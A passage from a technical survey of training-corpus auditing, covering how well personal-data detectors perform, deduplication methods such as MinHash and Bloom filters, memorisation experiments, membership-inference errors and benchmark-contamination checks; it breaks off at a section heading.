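*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger synthetic test, with 51 types of information in 25 languages. On the most sensitive group, which includes health, religion and criminal records, Presidio's recall was 7%, compared with 77% for the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Synthetic tests still need checking for missing labels, because a correct match with no label counts as a false one. Vats and colleagues had 25 records reread and estimated that fewer than 3.3% of items lacked labels. OpenAI found about 10,000 missing labels in the benchmark it used for Privacy Filter, affecting roughly one example in six. Leaving these out raised the filter's measured precision from 94.0% to 96.8%.

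### No misses in 100 documents

Some builders check a sample of the cleaned corpus for personal data left behind. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, did this for a collection of mainly Dutch, English and German text and code. They read 100 documents after software had replaced the personal data. They found some harmless text replaced by mistake, but no personal data that the software had missed.

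If a random sample of 100 documents contains no missed personal data, the true share of documents with missed data could still be up to about 3% at the usual 95% level, or 30,000 documents in a million. When the true share is p, the chance of drawing such a clean sample is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. For any clean sample, the rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of documents checked. To bring the limit down to one document in a thousand, the team would have had to read 3,000 documents and find no missed personal data.

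The limit applies to the corpus as a whole. GPT-NL has 21 Dutch collections, including court rulings, council papers and teaching materials, and 100 documents spread evenly over these would give fewer than five to each. Even with five clean documents, the missed share in one collection could be as high as 45%. (The rule of three is too rough for samples this small, so that figure comes from the exact formula.)

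A clean sample also does not establish high recall. If only ten of the 100 documents originally contained personal data, with one item each, the software had ten chances to miss something. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a recall of only 74%. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that, because the sample was small, some personal data may remain. If they also reported how many items the software replaced correctly in the sample, readers could calculate the lower limit on recall.

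### Errors by language, country and genre

A single recall figure can hide large differences between languages. In OpenAI's test with a clue before each identifier, Privacy Filter found 95.6% of identifiers in English, but between 71.5% (Turkish) and 82.1% (Korean) in eleven other languages. At these rates, if an English corpus and a Turkish one held the same number of identifiers, the filter would find about a quarter fewer in the Turkish one, making it look cleaner.

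Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found a steeper drop from English to other languages for people's names in encyclopedia-style text. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is close to zero if either is, was 0.40 in English, 0.05 in Italian, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI trained the filter to mark private individuals, and encyclopedias mostly name public ones. This mismatch probably lowers all four scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why Italian is so far below English.

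Some languages have hardly any tools for detecting personal data. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) reports that about 7.9% of its corpus's 819,322 documents contain a string shaped like an email address, and that Presidio does not support Somali. An email pattern works in any language that uses ordinary addresses, but counting Somali names would need a new detector. Country also matters, separately from language, as in the example of Ilse Brandt's London phone number.

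Genre affects both kinds of error. Uppala found that Privacy Filter had 82% recall and 32% precision on medical questions, and 49% recall and 64% precision on financial documents. Presidio's precision was 23–25% on the maths tutoring sessions in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), where ordinary numbers are easy to mistake for identifiers. On the court judgments in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), Presidio missed every case number, although a case number is enough to identify the person who brought the case.

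A detector's error rate can vary as much between programming languages as between human ones. The detector for secret keys used for *SantaCoder* had a precision of almost 80% on its 400 files. When the *StarCoder* team tested much the same tools on a broader set of programming languages, precision for keys fell to 3.6%, with many false matches in Go and C#. The team also improved its email pattern after seeing the errors on this test set, which raised the pattern's F1 score on the same files from 81.8% to 96.8%. Part of that gain may not carry over to new text, so a final audit should use a sample that nobody has used to adjust the detector.

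### The privacy cost of labelling

Every audit of real text exposes personal data to more people. Subramani and colleagues chose not to hire annotators, which kept their samples small. Larson and Leach also rejected crowdsourcing, both because of its cost and because many more people would have read the pages.

The *StarCoder* project hired 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to label 22,950 items, paying them about $27 each on average, or $38,000 in total. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), neither patterns nor commercial tools had met the project's requirements, and the project chose its labelling service largely for fair and transparent pay. The files were already public, which weakens the privacy objection to having people read them but doesn't remove it, because paying people to look for passwords makes any that had gone unnoticed more dangerous.

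Auditors can limit how much personal data labellers see. A labeller can usually judge a phone number with its last four digits hidden, and seeded tests involve no real people. The finished labels also need protection because they amount to a verified list of personal data. The *StarCoder* team released its labelled files only to people who applied for access.

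## Finding duplicate and near-duplicate text

Scans for repeated text also produce false matches and misses, but these errors are harder to define than errors in detecting phone numbers, because whether two pages are copies depends on the definition the corpus builder chooses. The definitions in use range from character-for-character identity to similar meaning.

### Identical documents

The strictest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never share one, so a program can find copies by looking for repeated codes. This is fast enough that Dahir merged and hashed 1.37 million Somali documents on a laptop in 83 seconds.

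One changed character produces a completely different code, so the rowing club's two notices, one for Thursday and one for Tuesday, would not match. Builders can make hashing slightly more tolerant by ignoring differences they consider unimportant. Before hashing, Dahir converted the text to lower case and reduced every run of spaces to a single space. By this test, 17.3% of the documents from HPLT v2, a web collection already cleaned by its makers, repeated an earlier document. More than half of the remaining HPLT documents contained garbled characters. Dahir repaired these only after hashing, so copies that differed only in their garbling passed as unique at this stage.

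The makers of RealNews, a collection of news articles, looked for duplicates by hashing only the first 100 characters of each article. This misses many copies, because newspapers often change the opening of an agency story. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) describe two copies of a story that differ only in that one starts with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". With looser matching, they found that 13.6% of RealNews articles still had a near-duplicate in the collection.

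### Repeated passages

Two documents that differ overall can still share a long passage. One way to find such passages is with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text, and a suffix array lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Suffixes that start with the same string are grouped together in this list, which makes repeated strings easy to find. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana".

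Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of a corpus into one sequence, sorted its suffixes into an array and looked for neighbouring suffixes that shared at least 50 tokens. They then removed the shared passage from one of the two documents. The running time grows only in proportion to the length of the corpus, but the array needs 8 bytes per token, or about 1.2 terabytes for C4. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4, although its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

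The method finds only unbroken matches of at least 50 tokens, so it misses page templates with a new place name or date every 40 tokens and any document shorter than 50 tokens.

### Overlapping word sequences

To find copies with small changes, corpus builders usually compare sets of short overlapping word sequences, called shingles or n-grams. Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997) developed this approach and applied it to every document they had from the early web. Among other uses, they suggested it could help identify violations of intellectual property rights.

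Take two versions of a sentence, "Thursday's junior session is off" and "Tuesday's junior session is off". Each has four two-word shingles:

- Version A: "Thursday's junior", "junior session", "session is", "is off"
- Version B: "Tuesday's junior", "junior session", "session is", "is off"

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items in both, divided by the number of items in at least one:

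J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here three shingles occur in both versions and five occur in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Three-word shingles give 2/4, or 0.5. Five-word shingles give zero, because each sentence has only one and the two differ.

The similarity score also depends on where a change occurs. The club's full notice has 23 words, so it has 19 five-word shingles. Changing the first word alters only one shingle, so the two versions share 18 of 20 distinct shingles and their similarity is 0.90. Changing "treasurer" to "secretary" in the middle of the notice alters five shingles, and the similarity falls to 14/24, or 0.58. Many builders set the threshold at 0.8, which would make the first pair near-duplicates and the second pair separate documents, although both pairs differ by one word.

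Edit similarity avoids this problem. It equals 1 − E/L, where E is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. With edits and length counted in words, it is about 0.96 for both pairs. But it takes much longer to compute, so Lee and colleagues used it only to check pairs that a faster method had already found.

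Jaccard similarity also works badly when one text is much longer than the other. If a 1,000-word newsletter reprints the whole notice, the similarity is only 0.02, but containment, the share of the shorter text's shingles that also occur in the longer one, is 1. Kocur (2026) used Jaccard similarity to remove near-duplicates from *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish print from 1800 to 1918, and then tested 2,944 documents for containment. About 6% still had at least half their content in the training part of the corpus.

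### MinHash

C4's 365 million documents make about 67 million billion pairs. Checking them all would take more than 2,000 years at a million comparisons per second. MinHash shortens each comparison by replacing a document's shingles with a small set of numbers called a signature.

Suppose a hash function gives every shingle a random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. The two versions of the club's sentence contain five different shingles in total, each equally likely to have the smallest number. If one of the three shared shingles has it, both versions have the same minimum. If "Thursday's junior" or "Tuesday's junior" has it, the minimums differ, because only one version contains that shingle. The probability that the minimums match is therefore 3/5, which is the Jaccard similarity. The same reasoning applies to any two sets.

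A single hash function shows only whether the minimums agree, so the program repeats the process with k different functions. The share of the k minimums that agree estimates the similarity J, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). With 64 functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.05, so the estimate usually falls between 0.7 and 0.9. Halving that error requires four times as many functions.

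### Banding

Signatures make each comparison fast, but there are still far too many pairs to compare them all. Locality-sensitive hashing therefore sorts documents into groups and compares only those in the same group. The usual version divides each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all r numbers agree in at least one band.

If the similarity of two documents is s, then each number in their signatures agrees with probability s. A whole band agrees with probability sʳ and fails to agree with probability 1 − sʳ. All b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the chance that the pair becomes a candidate is:

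P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 5 numbers each, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 agree on any given band with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. They fail to agree on all 20 bands with probability 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so they match on at least one band and become a candidate pair with probability 0.9996. The probability of becoming a candidate pair falls to 0.47 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0.05 at 0.3.

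Corpus builders choose quite different settings. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines several web corpora in many languages, uses 14 bands of 8 hashes. The table gives the chance, calculated from the formula, that a pair becomes a candidate under each setting.

| Setting | Numbers stored per document | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 (the example above) | 100 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.9996 | Almost 1 |
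| 16 bands of 4 (Dahir) | 64 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.9998 | Almost 1 |
| 8 bands of 8 (Kocur) | 64 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 14 bands of 8 (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) | 112 | 0.0009 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | 9,000 | Almost 0 | 0.0004 | 0.995 | Almost 1 |

Dahir and Kocur store the same number of values per document and use the same threshold of 0.8, but Kocur's setting misses 23% of the pairs exactly at the threshold, while Dahir's misses almost none. (Dahir's paper gives 0.984 as the probability of catching such a pair, but the formula gives 0.9998.) However, Dahir's setting also produces many candidates that aren't near-duplicates. Longer signatures, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, allow a much sharper cut-off but require more storage and computation.

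False candidates do little harm if the program checks each one before deleting anything. Dahir computed the exact Jaccard similarity of every candidate pair. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes the same check for an AI model called Beam and acknowledges that the method can miss pairs above the threshold. Other pipelines skip the check. The one described in *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) removes a document as soon as one of its bands matches a band of an earlier document. Such a pipeline has no exact threshold. With 20 bands of 5, it would delete nearly half of the documents that are only 0.5 similar to one already in the corpus.

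### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact record of the items a program has already processed. It starts as a long row of zeros. For each item, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program changes those positions to ones. If a later item's positions are all ones already, the program treats it as a repeat. This method never misses a repeat, but it also flags some new items as repeats because different earlier items can together have filled the same positions.

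A Bloom filter with 10 bits per item and seven hash functions wrongly flags about 0.8% of new items as repeats. A filter for whole documents would need less than half a gigabyte for C4. The builder has to know the size of the corpus in advance, because the error rate rises to about 14% if twice as many documents arrive as planned. Yang and colleagues measured this increase in LSHBloom, a system that stores MinHash bands in a Bloom filter. Their system instead keeps a sorted list of bands on disk, at 128 bytes per document, and they have used it on more than 30 billion documents.

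Developers often combine exact and near-duplicate detection. The training data for a model described in *K2-V2* (2025) went through a Bloom filter, which removed exact copies with little computation, and then through a MinHash search for near-duplicates across 99 snapshots of Common Crawl and various curated sources.

A Bloom filter can also store word sequences instead of whole documents. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used one to compare documents from all 30 sources. They counted two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Because a Bloom filter doesn't record where a sequence came from, a page pasted together from several earlier pages would probably count as a duplicate too.

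### Matching by meaning

"The under-18s won't be rowing on Thursday" means much the same as "Thursday's junior session is off", but the sentences share no two-word sequence. A corpus builder needs embeddings to match them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and the model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Software then measures how close two lists are, usually by the angle between them.

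Embeddings can find paraphrases and, if the model was trained on both languages, translations. But the model would probably also place "Thursday's junior session is on" very close to the original, even though the two sentences have opposite meanings. Running the model on every document takes a lot of computation. Different models also produce different matches, so embedding-based counts are harder to reproduce than MinHash counts. Yang and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. It makes sense to remove copies first with methods that need less computation, then use embeddings only on what remains.

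### Choosing a threshold and a unit

Published thresholds range from 0.8 to 0.95. Dahir, Kocur and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* all use 0.8, while Beam's makers used 0.95 for the tasks they trained their model on after its main training. These thresholds are less comparable because they apply to sequences of different lengths. Beam's makers compared sequences of seven characters, Kocur used five words and Dahir used three words.

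Suppose somebody copies a 500-word page and replaces a few words that are far apart. Each replacement changes 20 of the page's 481 20-word sequences. Under the Common Pile rule, the copy still counts as a duplicate after two replacements but not after three. With five-word shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, the copy would still count as a duplicate after eleven. The Common Pile rule is therefore much stricter than a 90% threshold sounds, and it probably leaves many lightly edited copies in the corpus.

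Builders must also decide whether to remove whole documents or only the repeated passages. Removing documents leaves the remaining text intact but misses a long passage that occurs in thousands of otherwise different pages. Removing passages eliminates that repetition but leaves gaps in the pages. As Lee and colleagues point out, text that credits an author often occurs in many documents, so removing repeated passages may delete the credit and keep the content.

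### One source or all of them

Searching for duplicates within each source misses documents that occur once in each of two sources. Van Oort and colleagues removed duplicates from the individual collections of the GPT-NL corpus but did not compare the collections with one another. They warn that three of the collections, which contain council papers, official announcements and other government documents, may include the same document several times. These three supply 19.5 billion of the corpus's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, so the overlap could be large.

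Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) did even less deduplication for *Common Corpus*, a collection of about two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Their early experiments found a negligible rate of duplication, which they think is because libraries and archives have good reason not to digitise the same text twice. They relied mainly on sources that others had already deduplicated and on the metadata of PDF files.

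Kocur's results give their explanation some support. The Polish corpus also consists mostly of scanned periodicals and books, and near-duplicates made up only 0.225% of its bytes. But scanning errors hide copies. Suppose two scans of the same book each have 5% of their words wrong, in different places. A five-word shingle matches only if all five words are right in both scans, which happens 60% of the time, so the Jaccard similarity of the two scans is 0.43. With Kocur's setting, the method would find such a pair about 1% of the time. An error rate of 5% is realistic, since Kocur found 0.68% of characters wrong in the legible passages, which would put an error in roughly one six-letter word in 25. Kocur calls the 0.225% a lower bound, partly because the method can't match a scan in old spelling with a modern transcription of the same work.

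The explanation also doesn't cover all of Common Corpus. About 283 billion of its tokens are program code, and programmers often copy one another's files. The code would be worth checking separately even if the books and newspapers contain few duplicates.

### Which copy to keep, and how many

After finding matching pairs, most programs join them into clusters and keep one document from each cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. Boilerplate text can link huge numbers of pages this way. Most of the near-duplicate clusters that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, but one contained 250,933 documents. Yang and colleagues avoid building clusters because doing so can group documents that have little in common.

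Dahir and Kocur keep the longest document in each cluster, which is sensible when the shorter ones are truncated copies. Yang and colleagues keep whichever document arrived first, because their system is for corpora that grow over time. If a publisher later withdraws a dataset, the system can delete the dataset and remove it from the index, but it does not restore documents from other sources that it had rejected as copies of the withdrawn ones. To recover them, the builder has to process the affected sources again.

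A builder can record how many copies of a text there were, rather than just keeping one, and show the model a popular text three times, say, instead of 3,000. *K2-V2* gives control over repetition as the main reason for near-deduplication. Its makers reduced each cluster to one document and then chose what to repeat. Kandpal and colleagues also removed duplicates and then repeated their better sources up to six times in a training run of one trillion tokens. A low duplication rate in a corpus therefore doesn't mean that a model saw each document only once.

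### Different documents that look like copies

Separate court rulings are easily mistaken for duplicates because they contain a lot of standard wording, and a short ruling that merely upholds a lower court's decision may contain little else. *HUKUKBERT* (2026), which describes a language model for Turkish law, removed nearly two million decisions of Turkey's Supreme Court of Appeals that were identical or very similar to others, using a similarity threshold of 0.90. This was probably reasonable for teaching a model legal language, but many of the deleted documents were presumably separate cases with different parties, which would matter to a researcher who wants to count appeals or a buyer who pays per case. The more than 750,000 Dutch rulings in the GPT-NL corpus also share section titles and have similar opening and closing phrases.

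Pages generated from a template cause the same problem. In Wikipedia text, Lee and colleagues' method matched the pages for two categories of the same television award, which were nearly identical apart from the category. In C4, Elazar and colleagues found a group of pages from a phone lookup site with the same wording but different phone numbers. Removing all but one of these pages as near-duplicates would also remove nearly all of the phone numbers, so a scan for personal data will give different results before and after deduplication.

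Licence texts can make unrelated files look alike. Two files with different 20-word scripts below the same 200-word software licence have a Jaccard similarity of 0.83 with five-word shingles. Removing the licence before comparing the files solves this. Kandpal and colleagues removed licence statements and other boilerplate from their text sources before looking for duplicates. If a seller has to show the terms for each file, though, the licence text needs to be kept somewhere, such as in a separate field.

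Quotations rarely affect methods that compare whole documents, because a quoted passage is usually a small part of the page. Methods that look for repeated passages do find quotations. They can remove a paragraph of a constitution from an essay about that paragraph, which leaves the essay hard to follow.

### Copies that look different

All methods based on shared words miss translations. The GPT-NL corpus, for example, includes European laws in several languages and 6.2 billion tokens of video transcripts machine-translated into Dutch from English and Spanish. Missing them may not matter to somebody training a model, since translations can help the model learn how languages correspond. It matters more to a buyer paying for new information or a rights holder looking for copies of a book.

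Paraphrases are equally hard to find. Van Oort and colleagues turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into Dutch sentences and had a language model reword them. The corpus has 1.3 billion tokens of this text. If the same facts occur in other collections, the wording will be different and a MinHash search won't detect the overlap. As more corpora include model-rewritten text, word-based methods will probably miss a growing share of the repetition.

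### Comparing two duplication rates

Lee and colleagues searched four corpora with the same two methods: MinHash with a check of edit similarity, and a search for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. The corpora included LM1B, a collection of single sentences from news text, and Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated passages |
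|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

LM1B has the second-highest rate by one method and the lowest by the other, mainly because 90% of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens. Elazar and colleagues found no exact duplicates in C4, which gives it a third rate, 0%. A seller could therefore correctly quote 0%, 3% or 7% for C4.

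Even with the same detection method, duplication rates depend on what is counted. In the Pile, 66% of the documents (139 million) are identical to at least one other. These documents form 64.6 million clusters, so keeping one from each would delete 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus. Comparing the 66% with another corpus's deletion rate would make the Pile look nearly twice as repetitive as it should.

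The scope of the search also has a large effect on how much duplication is found. If every document in a corpus occurs twice, a full scan finds a copy of each one. But in a random sample of 1% of the corpus, only about 1% of the sampled documents will have their copy in the sample too, so the corpus looks almost free of duplicates. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in real data: the share of documents they removed from each new batch rose as the collection grew. Drawing a random sample of documents and searching the entire corpus for copies of each gives a better estimate.

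Two published duplication rates are comparable only if they use the same method, threshold and scope. The method includes details such as how the builder cleaned the text, what counted as one document, the shingle length and the number of bands. Yang and colleagues note that these details determine which similarities a system can detect. Few corpus descriptions give all of them. A buyer with access to both corpora should run one program with the same settings on each, and ignore the published rates.

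## Testing what repeated text does to a model and to its test results

Corpus builders remove duplicates largely because they expect a model to retain text that it trains on many times. The evidence mostly supports this expectation. But the number of copies is only one of several things that determine how much a model retains, and a corpus scan doesn't measure the others.

### Early evidence on repetition

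Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and had it generate text without a prompt. More than 1% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages that also occur word for word in the training data. A model trained on C4 with the duplicates removed produced about a tenth as much copied text and was no worse at predicting new text.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a model is more likely to regenerate a passage the more often it occurs in training, according to Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found log-linear growth, according to *Merlin* (2026), which means that every tenfold increase in copies adds about the same amount of memorisation. If so, cutting a passage from 1,000 copies to 500 removes less than a third of the memorisation that one tenfold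 increase adds, while cutting it to a single copy removes the amount added by three such increases.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. They planted 100 invented patients, each with a made-up drug name, among 5,000 synthetic medical records, and repeated these patients' records between 1 and 64 times. The models generally predicted the drug names better after more copies. However, each repetition level had different patients, and some of the names were harder to predict from the start.

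Studies of what a model retains from an ordinary corpus have a similar weakness. Text that occurs thousands of times on the web is often boilerplate, which a model could predict fairly well anyway, so it is hard to tell how much repetition contributes to what the model retains. Researchers can solve this by inserting chosen texts into the training data and randomizing how often each one occurs.

### Hubble: the same texts at different repetition counts

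In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They started from DCLM, a web corpus whose makers had already removed duplicates, and deleted 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. The insertions included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. They inserted most items 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens.

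The team trained models of both sizes on 100 billion tokens and on 500 billion, with the same insertions each time. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model retained less of the inserted text from the larger corpus at the same number of copies. It retained texts after fewer copies than the smaller model did.

The number of copies needed also depends on how retention is measured. For Wikipedia passages, four copies in 100 billion tokens made the text measurably more predictable to the 8-billion-parameter model, but verbatim reproduction began to show a difference only at 16 copies.

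Membership tests also measure retention, by using a model's predictions to guess whether the model trained on a given text. The table shows the best result from four such tests on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that the test ranks a text from the training data above one the model never trained on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

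| Copies in training | Passages from less popular books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A text's effect on this model ranges from almost undetectable with one copy to unmistakable with 64. Between those counts, the effect varies with the kind of text.

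The same number of copies therefore poses a different risk in different training runs. Sixteen copies amount to one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller Hubble corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger one. If only the rate mattered, a passage would need 2,400 copies in a run of 15 trillion tokens, the length of Apertus's training run, to have the same effect as 16 copies in 100 billion. The true number is probably lower, because the longest runs usually train larger models, which retain more, but the Hubble experiments were far too small to test this directly.

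A buyer can tell little about memorisation from a seller's maximum duplicate count alone. The buyer also needs to consider the size of the model, how much other text will be in the training run, and how many times the model will pass through the purchased data.

### Early and late exposure

How much a model memorises a text also depends on when in training it sees the text. In separate runs with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of the training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they all came in the last quarter, the model retained more than one trained with insertions throughout. They recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

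Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, give a reason to be cautious about this advice. They continued training existing models of up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, and put five copies of two benchmarks into the first 2 billion. The models' scores on these benchmarks rose sharply, but by the end of this training they had fallen back to about the same level as those of models trained without the copies.

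The researchers then trained both groups further on the benchmarks' official practice questions, which exclude the test questions. This brought back a gap of more than 2 points in nearly every case, and up to 4 points in the smallest model. The error bars don't include variation between training runs, so part of a gap this small could be due to chance. But if the result holds up, a model can keep information that ordinary tests no longer detect. The Hubble timing results don't rule this out, because they come from models that had no such further training.

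### How much a near-copy counts

Deduplication leaves many altered copies in a corpus, and models learn from these too. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training data of four small models. They worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. A copy with half of its tokens replaced was still equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19.

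The usual search for near-duplicates would miss even the lightly altered copies. Suppose each passage is a separate document and the corpus builder compares sequences of five tokens. Replacing ten tokens at random leaves about 56 of the 96 sequences intact, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the search would leave the altered copy in the corpus, even though it has more than half the effect of an exact copy.

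Near-copies are common in real data. In SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies that differed in about 10% of their tokens. At 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy each, these add the equivalent of 1,800 exact copies. A scan that counts only exact repeats would miss nearly two-thirds of the combined effect.

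Near-copies also make it less useful to delete a single record. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned 1,000 models on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some of the answers had four near-copies, each with one token changed. Compared with a unique record, adding or leaving out one of these records affected the model's predictions only about a third as much, yet the model's answers were about five times as close to the original text. Someone who persuades a developer to remove one page about them may therefore gain little if similar pages remain.

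In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, shared words mattered much more than shared meaning, and paraphrases contributed mainly through the words they kept from the original. Code may be different, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues looked for functions that a model reproduces in a new form.

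The researchers gave each model the opening line of a function from its training data, and the code before it, and had it write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. A function counted as memorised if the two functions behaved the same way at least 80% of the time, their text was not closely similar, and an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, failed the same test.

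This happened for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers had selected functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules that an owner might want to protect, so these rates don't apply to code in general. A check for similar text would have missed more than 90% of the functions that the agent flagged. Memorisation was associated with the number of functions of similar meaning in the training data. A company worried about its code would need to look for more than copied text, both in the corpus and in the model's output.

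### False positives in membership tests

Rights holders and auditors increasingly use membership tests as evidence that a developer trained on a particular work. To set a cut-off for such a test, an auditor usually trains comparison models without the work and measures how well they predict it. The cut-off might allow 1% of texts a model wasn't trained on to test positive. But the comparison models are usually trained without near-copies of the work too, whereas the training data of the model under investigation may contain many.

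Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured the resulting errors. They chose 200 news stories with near-copies on other sites and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the near-copies but not on the stories themselves. At a cut-off meant to give 1% false positives, the test wrongly identified 99.7% of the stories as training data. For stories without near-copies, the error rate stayed at 1% to 2%. At cut-offs meant to allow 5% false positives, four other published tests wrongly identified 58% to 97% of the stories with near-copies.

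Deduplication did not solve the problem. The researchers removed near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8, as Dahir and Kocur do, and trained again. Stories with a remaining near-copy at a similarity between 0.7 and 0.8 still tested positive 99% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rate was 92% for similarities between 0.5 and 0.7, and 10% for paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original, so most of the error comes from shared words.

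An auditor who knows about the near-copies can reduce false positives by including them when training the comparison models. For stories with eight near-copies, the false-positive rate was 70% with one included, 19% with two and 6% with four. But outside auditors rarely know all the versions of a story on the web, and they can't inspect a private corpus to see which ones it contains.

A positive result is still good evidence that the model trained on the text or a close copy of it. That may be enough for a newspaper that wants to show a developer used its words, but it doesn't show that the developer took the story from the newspaper's own site instead of a partner's, which could matter if only one of them had granted a licence. These experiments used fine-tuning, which leaves a much stronger trace of a text than pretraining on one copy among hundreds of billions of tokens. The Hubble tests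 barely detected single copies in ordinary pretraining, so a negative result there is weak evidence too.

### Searching for benchmark questions

Researchers usually look for test-set contamination by searching for word sequences that occur in both the training corpus and the benchmark. The developers of GPT-2 checked for shared sequences of eight words, and those of GPT-3 used 13. Newer checks often calculate how much of each question matches. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes a small language model, calls a question clean if less than 20% of its tokens fall within a matching sequence and dirty if at least 80% do. It then tests whether the model scores better on questions with more overlap.

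Here is an invented question: "A rowing club has 48 members. One third of them row on Saturday and a quarter of the rest row on Sunday. How many members do not row on either day?" It has 31 words. If the club's coach posts it online with "Monday" in place of "Saturday", the 12 words before the change and the 18 words after it still match.

With 13-word sequences, only the longer stretch counts, so 18 of the 31 words (58%) match and the question is neither clean nor dirty. With 20-word sequences, nothing matches and the question counts as clean. If the coach also changes "Sunday" to "Thursday", the answer is still 24, but the longest match is 12 words, so the 13-word check finds nothing either.

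The choice of sequence length can change whether contamination appears to affect a benchmark's results. For the larger model in *HRM-Text*, the effect of contamination on the reading test DROP was significant with 13-token sequences but not with 20-token ones. Short sequences catch more altered questions, but they also match common phrases and quotations that don't help a model answer the questions.

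Searching for matching text misses a question that someone has fully reworded, whatever length of match is required. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem, whatever their wording. They used embeddings to find candidates in all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and had another language model judge them. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

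Standard methods remove few of these matches. The 13-word check would have caught 6.1% of the CodeForces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP matches. Together, all the methods the researchers tried caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without ever seeing MBPP. The definition of a match also includes examples that solve a more general problem. A large code corpus without any such matches would hardly teach a model to program, so at least some of the overlap comes from the ordinary code a model learns from. CodeForces problems are more distinctive, so a match there is better evidence of a leak.

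### How much leaked questions raise scores

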